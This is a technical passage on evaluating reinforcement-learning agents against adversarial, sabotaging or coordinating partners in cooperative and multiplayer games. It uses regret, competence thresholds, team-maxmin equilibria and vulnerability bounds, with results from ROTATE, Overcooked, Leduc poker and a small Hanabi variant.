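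Strictness is too demanding in longer games. A policy has to specify what to do in every situation, including many that never arise with a particular partner. Changing what it does in those situations does not affect the result with that partner, so hardly any policy is the only best response.

Another fix is to exclude weakly dominated policies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. H weakly dominates S because the two tie against S and H does better against everything else. In a two-player game with finitely many policies, this fix is equivalent to requiring a best response to some partner who plays every policy with positive probability. It solves the problem in the sabotage matrix without excluding useful mixtures.

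But it fails if the players repeat the game ten times and can see each other's moves. Consider an adversary that plays S nine times and then T. This strategy suits a partner who nearly always plays S for nine rounds, then plays T if the adversary has played S throughout, and otherwise picks H or T at random. With that partner, the adversary earns about −8 in total, compared with about −8.5 if it breaks the pattern early. The adversary is therefore admissible, even though it sabotages nine of the ten rounds.

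This adversary brings the total down to −9 when the tested agent always plays H. Against a similar adversary that can end on H instead, every tested policy that never plays S scores between −9 and −8.5 on a scale from −10 to 10, so the scores again barely distinguish the agents.

Requiring the partner to be rational too would not exclude that partner, so it does not answer the obvious objection that nobody would behave that way. If both players follow the partner's rule, they play S together for nine rounds and match in the tenth. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, so they are in equilibrium, though a very bad one.

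This adversary is identifiable because it never does well with anyone. Its best possible total is −8, while two players who always choose H earn 10. Requiring a minimum level of competence would exclude it, although the evaluator would have to choose the level. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROTATE* that such a minimum still allows sabotage if it applies only from the start of the game. For example, a chef would pass if it cooked perfectly with anyone who returned the handshake and blocked the plate dispenser otherwise.

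## Regret against competent partners

When a partner ruins a task, a low score doesn't reflect badly on the tested agent, because no other agent would have scored higher. Cooperative regret allows for this. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues define it as the gap between the best return possible with a given partner and the return the tested agent gets with that partner. If *x* is the tested policy and *y* the partner's:

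*CR*(*x*, *y*) = max<sub>x′</sub> *u*(*x′*, *y*) − *u*(*x*, *y*)

Worst-case regret is the largest value of *CR*(*x*, *y*) over all partners in the admissible set. Lower is better, and 0 means that no agent could have done better with any of these partners.

In the sabotage matrix, players earn 1 for matching on H or T, 0 for a mismatch, and −1 if either plays S. Every policy therefore has a regret of 0 with a partner who plays S.

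| Tested policy | Partner plays H | Partner plays T | Partner plays S | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always H | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H and T equally often | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always S | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Partners who mix the three actions don't raise any of the worst cases. All four policies have the same guaranteed payoff, but regret ranks the equal mix first without S having to be ruled out by hand. Since the last column covers every possible partner, it is also population-independent.

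The idea comes from research on training environments. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The method has a target agent, a rival agent, and a third learner that designs environments for both. The designer's reward is the rival's return minus the target agent's, so it gains nothing from a maze with no exit, where both fail. The PAIRED agents that Lauffer and colleagues tested in STORM had trained in a similar way, with a partner in place of the maze.

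In a two-player zero-sum game, worst-case regret can rank policies differently from exploitability. Suppose a safe policy earns 0 against everyone, while a risky one earns 10 against a weak opponent and −1 against a strong one. The game's value is 0, so exploitability is 0 for the safe policy and 1 for the risky one. But worst-case regret is 10 for the safe policy, because it wins nothing from the weak opponent, and only 1 for the risky one.

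### Choosing a competence threshold

A bad partner causes no regret if the tested agent's behaviour makes no difference to the outcome. Other bad partners can still cause the most regret, as in this example from *ROTATE*, where the tested agent chooses the row and the partner chooses the column.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

Neither A nor B has any regret with a partner who plays X, but B has a regret of 1 with a partner who plays Y. A search for the partner that causes the most regret therefore finds the one who plays Y, and this partner also gives every tested agent its lowest return.

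Wang and colleagues therefore add a competence threshold, *K*. A partner is competent if some policy earns at least *K* with it:

max<sub>x′</sub> *u*(*x′*, *y*) ≥ *K*

For *K* between 1 and 5, a partner passes if it plays Y with probability at most (5 − *K*)/4, and B's worst-case regret equals this maximum probability. The regret falls from 1 when *K* is 1 and every partner passes, to 0 when *K* is 5 and only a partner who always plays X passes.

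Changing the threshold can reverse the ranking of A and B. If A earned 4.5 instead of 5 with X, its worst-case regret would be 0.5 at either threshold, so B would rank above A when *K* is 5 and below A when *K* is 1.

An evaluator could instead apply the threshold to the worst-case return. In the sabotage matrix, consider a partner who plays S with probability *s* and H the rest of the time. The best possible return with this partner is (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*, so the partner passes if *s* is at most (1 − *K*)/2. A policy that plays H and T equally often earns (1 − *s*)/2 − *s* with it. At the largest permitted *s*, this comes to:

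1/2 − (3/2) × (1 − *K*)/2 = −0.25 + 0.75*K*

No other admitted partner gives the policy a lower return. The policy therefore scores 0.5 when *K* is 1, 0.125 when *K* is 0.5 and −0.25 when *K* is 0. Only the evaluator's choice of threshold changes the score, since the policy and the game stay the same and no new partners are collected. The policy's worst-case regret happens to stay at 1/2 for all three thresholds, because a partner who never plays S can cause that much regret.

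Setting *K* to the highest return that any team can achieve would leave the evaluator no discretion. It would also limit the test to partners capable of perfect teamwork, which in a game like Overcooked probably excludes most people.

### Competence from the start and in every state

ROTATE trains partners to be difficult but competent. In the simpler version of its objective, a partner's reward is the tested agent's regret plus *λ* times *b*(*y*), the best return possible with that partner. Theorem 1 in the paper shows how large *λ* must be to guarantee a given level of competence. Let *R*<sub>max</sub> be the highest return any team can achieve, and *R*<sub>min</sub> the lowest return to which any partner can hold the tested agent. The proof has three steps:

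1. A member of the best possible team would score at least *λR*<sub>max</sub>, since regret is never negative. The partner that maximises the objective must score at least as much.
2. That partner causes a regret of at most *b*(*y*) − *R*<sub>min</sub>.
3. Therefore (1 + *λ*)*b*(*y*) − *R*<sub>min</sub> ≥ *λR*<sub>max</sub>.

Rearranging gives the guarantee:

*b*(*y*) ≥ (*λR*<sub>max</sub> + *R*<sub>min</sub>)/(*λ* + 1)

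Setting *λ* to (*K* − *R*<sub>min</sub>)/(*R*<sub>max</sub> − *K*) guarantees a competence of *K*. In the sabotage matrix, for example, a *K* of 0.5 requires a *λ* of 3.

This guarantee concerns only what a partner can achieve from the start of the game. Suppose two players repeat the sabotage matrix for up to five rounds, and the game ends as soon as anyone plays S. One partner plays H until the tested agent fails to match it, then plays S. Another does the same with T. A player who knows the partner's strategy can earn 5 with either, so both partners pass the highest possible threshold.

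An agent that opens with the wrong action earns 0 and then −1, for a regret of 6. If it opens with H with probability *p*, its regret is at least 6(1 − *p*) with one partner and 6*p* with the other, so it is at least 3 with one of them. With forgiving partners, who keep playing H or keep playing T whatever happens, an agent could open at random and then copy its partner's last move, and its regret would be only 1/2.

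Per-state competence requires that some agent could still do well with the partner from the states that arise during play. This rules out unforgiving partners, because no agent can do well with them once they have settled on S. ROTATE's full objective therefore also includes regret and competence measured from the middle of games. Some of its training games start in positions that the partner reached with the tested agent, and continue with the best response to the partner in the agent's place.

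A second theorem gives a similar guarantee for this objective, but it covers only the partner's average competence over the states visited, so a partner could still play very badly in a few of them. Those states also depend on how the tested agent plays, so two agents may face different sets of admissible partners even when the evaluator uses the same settings for both.

The rule can exclude partners that were not trained to do harm. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its designers may have wanted a safe robot, or its training may have rewarded it for making another agent fail. Wang and colleagues call only the second case sabotage, because they define sabotage by the training objective, not the behaviour. But in a narrow kitchen nobody can finish a dish once the robot has stopped, so a strict per-state test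 would exclude the robot in both cases, even though a deployed agent might well meet a robot like this.

### How ROTATE performed

ROTATE alternates between making partners and training an agent to work with them. It freezes the agent, trains a new partner along with a best response to that partner, and adds the partner to a pool. The agent then trains with partners drawn evenly from the pool.

Wang and colleagues first tested the objective on the five-round sabotage game, which has 341 possible histories before it ends. When they counted regret only from the start of the game, the final partner was almost certain to play S after more than a third of these histories. With ROTATE's full objective, the probability was close to 0 after all of them. Adding a competence term to the simpler objective helped less, and the average probability of sabotage was still 0.21 with *λ* at 5.

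They then compared ROTATE with six other methods on a food-gathering game and five Overcooked kitchens. One of the six, Minimax Return, trains the agent with partners that minimise its return. The table's averages are percentages of food eaten for the gathering game and game scores for Overcooked. The lowest scores are shares of the best known return with the same partner.

| Task | ROTATE, average | Minimax Return, average | ROTATE, lowest with any partner | Minimax Return, lowest with any partner |
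|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering food | 89.5 | 19.0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

ROTATE had the highest average of the seven methods on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where Minimax Return came first. In that kitchen each chef can cook alone, so an agent that has learned not to rely on its partner does well. Minimax Return came last in the gathering game and in Forced Coordination, where an agent can achieve little without its partner's help.

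ROTATE's top result on five of the six tasks still depends partly on which partners were chosen. Each task had between 9 and 13 partners, drawn from ordinary training with different random seeds and rewards, hand-written scripts, and BRDiv, one of the methods in the comparison. The researchers dropped candidates that added no diversity. When they used imitations of human players instead, ROTATE had the highest average in two of the five kitchens, down from four, though no other method was clearly better in the remaining three.

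Intermediate weights for competence produced the best agents on three of the six tasks, and higher weights did so on the other three. Adding a competence term to the simpler objective narrowed its gap to ROTATE on most of the tasks, so the per-state rule may matter less on these tasks than in the sabotage game.

Estimating regret requires a best response to each partner, and training may not find one. In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round of training, though true regret cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to training their best responses too briefly. Apart from chance, a weak best response always makes regret look too low, and a partner who passes the threshold with a weak best response would also pass with a perfect one.

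### Conventions that no agent can reconcile

Even an ideal agent can have a high worst-case regret. In an example from *ROTATE*, two agents each take one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they take different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. If success is worth 1, every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 with at least one of these partners. This regret is irreducible because the partners' conventions conflict. ROTATE trains its agent evenly with the whole pool of partners because concentrating on the hardest ones could waste training on conflicts the agent cannot resolve.

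More rounds give an agent time to adapt, but they also allow more kinds of partner. Suppose a partner in the five-round sabotage game has memorised a sequence such as H, T, T, H, T. Anyone who knows the sequence can match every remaining move, whatever has happened so far, so this partner passes even the strictest per-state test. There are 32 possible sequences, and no policy matches more than half the moves on average across all of them. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least 2.5 with at least one of these partners.

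An agent that picks H or T at random in every round has a regret of exactly 2.5 with each of these partners. An agent that opens at random and then copies its partner's last move has a regret of 4.5 with a partner who alternates. Random play therefore does better than copying on worst-case regret, although copying works far better with any partner who sticks to one convention.

An agent can sometimes avoid high regret even when its partners follow conflicting conventions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee et al., 2026) uses a task in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with partners that had learned to avoid certain positions, and so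 had many different habits, scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 with agents from other runs of the same method. Agents in this task can see where the others are going, so they have a chance to adapt before committing to a goal.

### Worst cases over a finite set of partners

Researchers often measure regret over a finite set of partners. An agent that expects to meet its training partners in certain proportions can learn the best policy for those proportions, but it may do badly if the actual proportions differ. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) addresses this with minimax-Bayes, a method from Bayesian statistics, by adjusting the proportions during training to make them as unfavourable to the agent as possible. One version of the method aims for the highest worst-case payoff, and another for the lowest worst-case regret.

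They tried both on a three-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. The agents trained with nine hand-written partners and with copies of themselves. The table gives the agents' results with copies and with 512 new partners, each a slight variation on one of the nine.

| What training aimed for | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case payoff | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
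| Lowest worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Highest average payoff in training | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

The agent trained for worst-case payoff learned to defect nearly all the time. Two constant defectors earn 3 each over three rounds, when they could have earned 12 each by cooperating, so this pairing alone gives a regret of 9. Training to minimise regret instead more than halved the worst-case regret and lowered the worst-case payoff by only 0.22.

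Villin and colleagues also prove that these worst-case results carry over to new partners who are similar enough to the training partners. If the action probabilities of old and new partners differ by less than *ε* in total, the worst-case payoff falls by at most *εT*<sup>2</sup>*M*/2, where *T* is the number of rounds and *M* the largest payoff in a round. Here *ε* was 0.5, so the bound was 0.5 × 9 × 5/2 = 11.25. The best worst-case payoff in training was 3 and payoffs can't be negative, so the bound guaranteed nothing, even though the agents coped well with the new partners.

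The results were less reassuring in a cooking game, where the researchers generated two sets of ten partners by the same procedure with different random seeds and trained agents with one set. The agent trained to maximise its worst-case payoff had a lowest return of 225 with the training set and 66 with the other set. An agent's worst case over one set of partners can therefore be a poor guide to its worst case over another, even when both sets are made the same way.

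*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures best-response proximity, which is a ratio instead of a difference. It divides the tested agent's return with each partner by the return of an approximate best response to that partner, then averages the middle half of the results. An agent that earns 50 when 100 is possible scores 0.5, and so does one that earns 5 when 10 is possible, although their regrets are 50 and 5. This keeps skilled partners from dominating the average, but an agent could fail completely with almost a quarter of its partners without lowering its score, because the average leaves out the lowest quarter.

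ZSC-Eval generates partners by adding rewards for particular events, such as picking up a plate, to the game's ordinary reward. It then selects a set of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, and adds less skilled versions of them. In two Overcooked kitchens, the resulting rankings of five training methods had correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 with rankings from games with people. Rankings based on self-play partners had correlations of 0.70 and 0.10. This suggests that ZSC-Eval's partners are a good choice for Overcooked, though with only five methods, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90. Someone still has to decide which events to reward, and the researchers acknowledge that these may not represent the partners an agent will meet.

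### Regret in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When the players' interests conflict, regret also penalises an agent for declining to exploit a cooperative partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.9, the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect every time, which earns 50. Tit-for-tat earns 30 against the same partner, so it has a regret of 20, while unconditional defection has none.

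| Tested policy | Regret with an unconditional cooperator | Regret with an unconditional defector | Regret with tit-for-tat | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

With these three counterparts, unconditional defection has the lowest worst-case regret. If the evaluator removed the unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat would have the lowest, at 1, compared with 10 for unconditional cooperation and 16 for unconditional defection.

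A competence threshold makes matters worse because it can exclude partners for defending themselves. The most anyone can earn is 50 with the unconditional cooperator, 30 with tit-for-tat and 10 with the unconditional defector. A threshold of 40 would therefore exclude tit-for-tat and leave only the unconditional cooperator, which doesn't defend itself.

Calculating regret from both players' combined payoff would not solve the problem. Against an unconditional defector, the combined payoff is highest when the tested agent always cooperates, since each round then yields 5 in total instead of 2. Unconditional cooperation would therefore have no regret, while tit-for-tat would have a regret of 27 because it refuses to be exploited.

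Nor can an evaluator avoid choosing counterparts by including all of them. Consider two counterparts who both cooperate in the first round. One then cooperates for ever if the tested agent opened with cooperation, and defects for ever if it opened with defection. The other does the reverse. Nine more rounds follow the first on average, and the tested agent's best course in those rounds is always to defect. The most it can earn after each opening is therefore:

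| Tested agent's opening | Counterpart that rewards cooperation | Counterpart that rewards defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 9 × 5 = 48 | 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 |
| Defect | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 5 + 9 × 5 = 50 |

Opening with defection loses 34 points with the counterpart that rewards cooperation, and opening with cooperation loses 38 with the other. If the agent opens with cooperation with probability *p*, its regret is at least 34(1 − *p*) with the first counterpart and 38*p* with the second. The larger of these bounds is smallest when *p* is 34/72, or about 0.47, where both are 17.9. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least about 18 with one of these counterparts. Much of any policy's worst-case regret arises because the agent can't know which counterpart it has met.

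Per-state competence could exclude both counterparts, since nobody can earn more than 1 a round with either after the wrong opening. It would exclude grim trigger for the same reason, although some real counterparts may well refuse to deal again with anyone who has cheated them. The rationality rule of Lauffer and colleagues would admit both counterparts. Even the one that rewards defection is a best response to a player that retaliates if it opened with defection but never if it opened with cooperation.

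Requiring counterparts to forgive mistakes is not enough either. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves this for games that never end, using partners with whom the long-run average payoff of repeating any given action does not depend on what happened before. In a coordination game with *N* actions, where a match earns 1, for every learning algorithm some such partner causes an average regret per round of almost ((*N* − 2)/*N*)<sup>2</sup>/2, which is 0.32 for ten actions.

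The partner in the proof knows how the algorithm learns. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the algorithm has almost certainly settled, then rewards only an action that the algorithm was unlikely to choose. If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner rewards any action, but only after the algorithm has repeated that action more times in a row than it is likely to.

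Loftin and Oliehoek suggest admitting only partners whose way of adapting makes sense given some plausible belief about the agent. In one version, the simplest partners ignore the past, those at the next level respond to the simplest ones, and so on up to a maximum level, which the evaluator would have to choose.

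## Worst cases with three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player the value of the game against any opponent. With three players, an equilibrium policy can lose badly even if the game is zero-sum, because two opponents can change their behaviour at the same time.

### When two opponents turn on the third

MacQueen and Wright illustrate the problem with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. An attack on player 0 wins *β* from it if it relaxes and nothing if it defends. When player 1 or 2 attacks the other, the attacker wins *β* only if the other is attacking player 0. The table gives the payoffs of players 0, 1 and 2, in that order, when player 0 relaxes.

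| | Player 2 attacks player 1 | Player 2 attacks player 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 attacks player 2 | 0, 0, 0 | −*β*, *β*, 0 |
| Player 1 attacks player 0 | −*β*, 0, *β* | −2*β*, *β*, *β* |

If player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, everyone gets 0. No player can do better by changing only its own policy, so the equilibrium gap is 0. Player 1 could switch to attacking player 0, but it would lose as much to player 2 as it won from player 0. But if players 1 and 2 both switch, player 0 loses 2*β* and the other two gain *β* each.

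Defending always gives player 0 a payoff of 0, while relaxing guarantees only −2*β*. Yet both policies can be part of an equilibrium in which player 0 gets 0. This could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium policy has the highest possible guaranteed payoff. The guaranteed payoff still shows that defending is safer, but the equilibrium gap no longer does.

Assuming that the opponents are self-interested doesn't determine player 0's payoff from relaxing. Once player 0's policy is fixed, the other two play a game between themselves. In the table, each one's payoff depends only on whom the other attacks, so neither can gain by switching, and all four cells are equilibria of this two-player game. Player 0's payoff from relaxing could therefore be 0, −*β* or −2*β*. In other games, two opponents may have several equilibria even without such ties, and the evaluator again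 has to select one.

MacQueen and Wright measure this kind of risk by a policy's vulnerability. Let *s* be the profile in which the agent trained, *s*<sub>i</sub> its own policy, and *S′* a set of policy combinations for the other players:

Vul<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *S′*) = *u*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) − min<sub>s′ ∈ S′</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s′*)

An agent's vulnerability is how much worse it could do with new counterparts than it did in training. If *S′* contains everything that players 1 and 2 could do, player 0's vulnerability in the relaxed equilibrium is 2*β*.

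Calculating vulnerability requires specifying *S′*, the set of counterparts. MacQueen and Wright use this set to express assumptions about opponents, such as that they might do anything, or that they also learned by self-play. Allowing every possible counterpart removes that choice, but the first term still depends on the agent's training partners. If player 0 had trained with two players who both attacked it, relaxing would have earned −2*β* in training, and the same policy would have a vulnerability of 0.

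### A game without a single value

Exploitability avoids this dependence on training partners by measuring from the value of the game, but a three-player game may not have a single value. In an example from *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019), three players each choose one of two actions, labelled 0 and 1 here. The first player loses 1 if both of the others choose the same action as it does, and otherwise gets 0. If the other two share the first player's loss, the payoffs always add to zero.

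Suppose the first player chooses 0 with probability *p*. It loses *p* on average to opponents who both choose 0, and 1 − *p* to opponents who both choose 1. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more, so the most the first player can guarantee is −1/2, which it does by choosing each action half the time.

Now suppose the opponents have to commit first, choosing 0 independently with probabilities *a* and *b*. The first player then loses *ab* on average by choosing 0, and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) by choosing 1. The product of these two losses is *a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller loss is at most 1/4. If *y* and *z* are the opponents' independent policies:

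max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y,z</sub> *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*, *z*) = −1/2

min<sub>y,z</sub> max<sub>x</sub> *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*, *z*) = −1/4

The minimax theorem makes these two quantities equal when there is only one opponent. Two opponents could restore the equality by both following a single coin toss, which would hold the first player to −1/2. Players who randomise separately can't do this, because they choose different actions half the time.

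The equal mix has an exploitability of 0 when measured from a baseline of −1/2, and 1/4 when measured from −1/4. No policy can reach 0 from the second baseline. Always choosing 0 guarantees only −1, so its exploitability is 1/2 from the first baseline and 3/4 from the second. Both baselines depend only on the game and rank the policies in the same order, but the choice between them matters if a rule sets a limit on the score or if someone compares scores from different games.

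The difference can be much larger with more players. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) extends the example to more opponents and actions, where the first player loses only if every opponent matches it. With six opponents and two actions, independent opponents can impose an average loss of only 1/64, while coordinated ones can impose a loss of 1/2. Such games are extreme cases. In random three-player games, *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) found that coordination raised the opponents' payoff by a factor of only about 1.15 when each player had many actions.

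Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams whose members share a payoff but randomise independently against a single adversary. As *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) explains, they showed that a team policy with the highest possible guarantee is always part of an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium is better for the team. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) presents this unique team payoff as a solution to the problem of selecting an equilibrium. In the example, −1/4 is therefore the first player's worst equilibrium payoff. Other equilibria give the first player more, such as 0 when both opponents always choose 0 and the first player always chooses 1.

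### Which baseline is easier to calculate

In a small game with three players, the best payoff that one player can guarantee is still easy to calculate. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) points out that the opponents can be treated as a single player, so linear programming works as it does in a two-player game. The other baseline, the lowest payoff to which independent opponents can hold a player, is much harder to calculate. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that with three players and *n* actions each, even approximating it to within 3/*n*<sup>2</sup> is NP-hard.

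Their proof turns a puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. In the game, two players each name a node and a colour. The third wins 1 if their answers break the puzzle's rules, or if it correctly guesses the node that one of them named. If the puzzle has a solution, the first two players can hold the third to 1/*n* on average, where *n* is the number of nodes. If it has none, the third can get at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*<sup>2</sup>). Anyone who could calculate the baseline accurately enough could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-hard.

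The result affects an evaluator who wants to know how far a fixed policy falls short of the payoff that independent opponents cannot stop the player from getting. The evaluator can still score the policy in a small game, since that only requires checking each combination of the opponents' actions.

### What coordination adds

When the tested policy is fixed and everyone moves once, coordination doesn't help the opponents. A coordinated plan is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, and its average result can't be worse for the agent than the worst of those combinations. Independent opponents can produce that worst combination too, if each plays its part. In the example, two opponents who always choose 0 hold the equal mix to −1/2 without tossing a coin. Tossing a coin helps them only against a player who knows their policies and can respond.

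The same argument covers agreements made before a longer game, because each opponent's complete plan can count as one action. It does not cover messages sent during the game if the opponents have private information. Celli and Gatti show this with a "spy", a team member who sees the adversary's move and only passes it on. Suppose the tested agent secretly picks one of ten numbers at random, one opponent sees the number, and the other has to name it. A message from the first opponent raises the second's chance of success from 10% to 100%.

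In poker, opponents could do the same by telling each other their cards, but *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) notes that the rules forbid a team to communicate during play. If everyone obeys the rules, the agent's guaranteed payoff follows from them, and the evaluator has nothing to choose. But a developer can seldom know whether an agent's future opponents will share a private channel, so the evaluator has to decide whether to include one in the game being tested.

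Assuming that the other players can communicate fully is the cautious choice, since extra messages between them can never raise the payoff an agent is guaranteed. It is also the easiest case to compute. Celli and Gatti show that a team that shares all its information can be treated as one player, so the game can be solved in polynomial time. The problem becomes computationally hard if the team can only make agreements before play or cannot communicate at all.

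Opponents who play repeatedly can sometimes coordinate without messages, because each can base its next move on the moves that both have seen. This gives them no advantage over an agent that remembers the whole game, since it has seen the same moves, but an agent with limited memory may be unable to predict moves that look independent but aren't. Bavly and Peretz prove that such coordination is at most proportional to the length of the opponents' memory divided by the length of the agent's. An agent that remembers far more than its opponents can therefore keep its payoff close to or above the lowest that independent opponents could force. If their memories are similar in length, the opponents in some games can push the agent's payoff almost as low as a coordinated team could.

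### Would everyone else combine?

In a constant-sum game, the other players collectively gain whatever the tested agent loses. A group that can share its winnings therefore has the same motive as a single opponent in a two-player game. The clearest case is one operator running several agents. Someone with five accounts at a poker table cares about their total winnings, so they will let one account lose to another. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* mentions a similar use for its theory, in which one agent controls several resources that cannot communicate. Copies of one AI model might also act together without an agreement, because they are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way.

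Treating the other players as a single player also restores much of the two-player theory. The game has a value again, and *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria* points out that equilibrium policies are interchangeable when a team can coordinate before play. An evaluator could then define exploitability as in two-player games, without collecting counterparts.

However, the resulting score can fail to measure the skill that matters most. Suppose three players divide 10 points. Each proposes a division, and if two proposals agree, that division takes effect. Otherwise, everyone gets 3⅓. The other two players can both propose taking 5 each and leaving the tested agent nothing, so every policy has a guaranteed payoff of 0. A negotiator who nearly always ends up in the winning pair gets the same score as one who is always left out.

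This resembles the effect of sabotage in cooperative tasks, but ruling out self-destructive counterparts would not exclude it, because both opponents profit from the deal. The worst case is doubtful because either opponent could also profit from a different deal. For example, the tested agent might offer one of them 6 points, which an independent player would have good reason to accept but a single operator controlling both opponents would not.

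The assumption is therefore reasonable for an agent that may face many accounts under one owner, but too pessimistic for one that mostly meets separate parties. An evaluator could instead let only two or three of the other players act together, but would then have to specify how the remaining players behave, and the score would again depend on a chosen set of counterparts.

### Games that split into pairs

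Some games with many players keep a useful guarantee without this assumption. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with some or all of the others, using the same policy in each, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those games. MacQueen and Wright study polymatrix games in which each pair's payoffs add up to a constant. Opponents gain nothing by coordinating against a player in such a game, because each affects that player's payoff only through their own two-player game.

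Self-play is also more reliable there. Unlike in the café game, the average policies that agents learn together still form an equilibrium when the agents use them separately.

Offense-Defense has this structure, so the structure alone doesn't protect a player. MacQueen and Wright add a second condition, subgame stability, which requires that when the whole game is in equilibrium, no player could gain more than *γ* in any single pair game by changing its policy. In Offense-Defense, *γ* is as large as *β*, because player 1 could gain *β* from player 0 by attacking it. Player 1 refrains only because it would lose as much to player 2.

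Few games split into pairs exactly. Let *δ* be the most by which any player's payoff differs from its payoff in a constant-sum polymatrix game that approximates the real one. For *n* players, MacQueen and Wright prove that a policy learned by self-play has a vulnerability of at most:

(*n* − 1)*γ* + 2*δ*

The proof has three steps:

1. Vulnerability is the difference between two payoffs, and switching to the approximate game changes each by at most *δ*. This accounts for 2*δ*.
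2. In the approximate game, the worst counterparts are simply the worst opponent in each pair game.
3. Each pair game is a two-player constant-sum game in which the agent's training profile is within *γ* of equilibrium, so the worst opponent can cost the agent at most *γ*. There are at most *n* − 1 such games.

The bound holds against every counterpart and for any self-play method that drives the players' average regret to zero. It requires the approximate game to be subgame-stable for all profiles within 2*nδ* of equilibrium, not only for exact equilibria. In Offense-Defense, *δ* is 0 and the bound is 2*β*, which is exactly how much player 0 can lose.

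MacQueen and Wright also prove a version that requires the game to split into pair games only for the policies that players are likely to use. Their motivating example is a card game called Bad Card, in which a player who stays in with a bad card loses *β* if either opponent calls but wins *β* if both fold. No sum of pair games can reproduce these payoffs, because each opponent's effect depends on what the other does. But folding a good card is never sensible, and once it is ruled out, the game splits exactly. The guarantee then applies only against opponents who never fold good cards.

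### Leduc poker and a small version of Hanabi

MacQueen and Wright tested this version of the bound on three-player Leduc poker. They trained 900 profiles with CFR+ from slightly different random starting points and divided them into 30 groups. For each group, they searched for a polymatrix game close to Leduc for those policies. On average, *δ* was about 0.009 and *γ* about 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. They then measured vulnerability by having the policies in each group play one another. The bounds were 1.89 to 3.05 times the measured vulnerability, and 2.51 times on average.

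The bound is therefore fairly tight, and these policies were safe with one another. All the opponents came from the same algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that the policies are safe with others. The group with the most varied policies also had the highest vulnerability, so a broader set might be more damaging. MacQueen and Wright also found that no player in any of the CFR+ profiles could gain more than 0.013 by changing policy alone. This is encouraging, because earlier work reported 0.130 for a similar algorithm, but it doesn't rule out larger losses when two opponents change together.

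A repeat of the experiment used a small cooperative game based on Hanabi. One player sees which of two hands the dealer has dealt and sends one of two signals. Everyone earns a point if the other two players both choose the action that matches the hand. Agents from different training runs learned opposite meanings for the signals, so an agent that always succeeded with its own partners could always fail with partners from another run, which gave it a vulnerability of about 1.

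The bound was also about 1, with *δ* at 0.5 and *γ* near 0. We can infer little about the game's structure from this agreement. The search had found a polymatrix game in which every outcome pays 0.5, and no player could have lost more than 1 in the real game because all its payoffs are 0 or 1. The useful result is that *δ* was more than 50 times as large as in Leduc.

### Diplomacy and multiplayer poker

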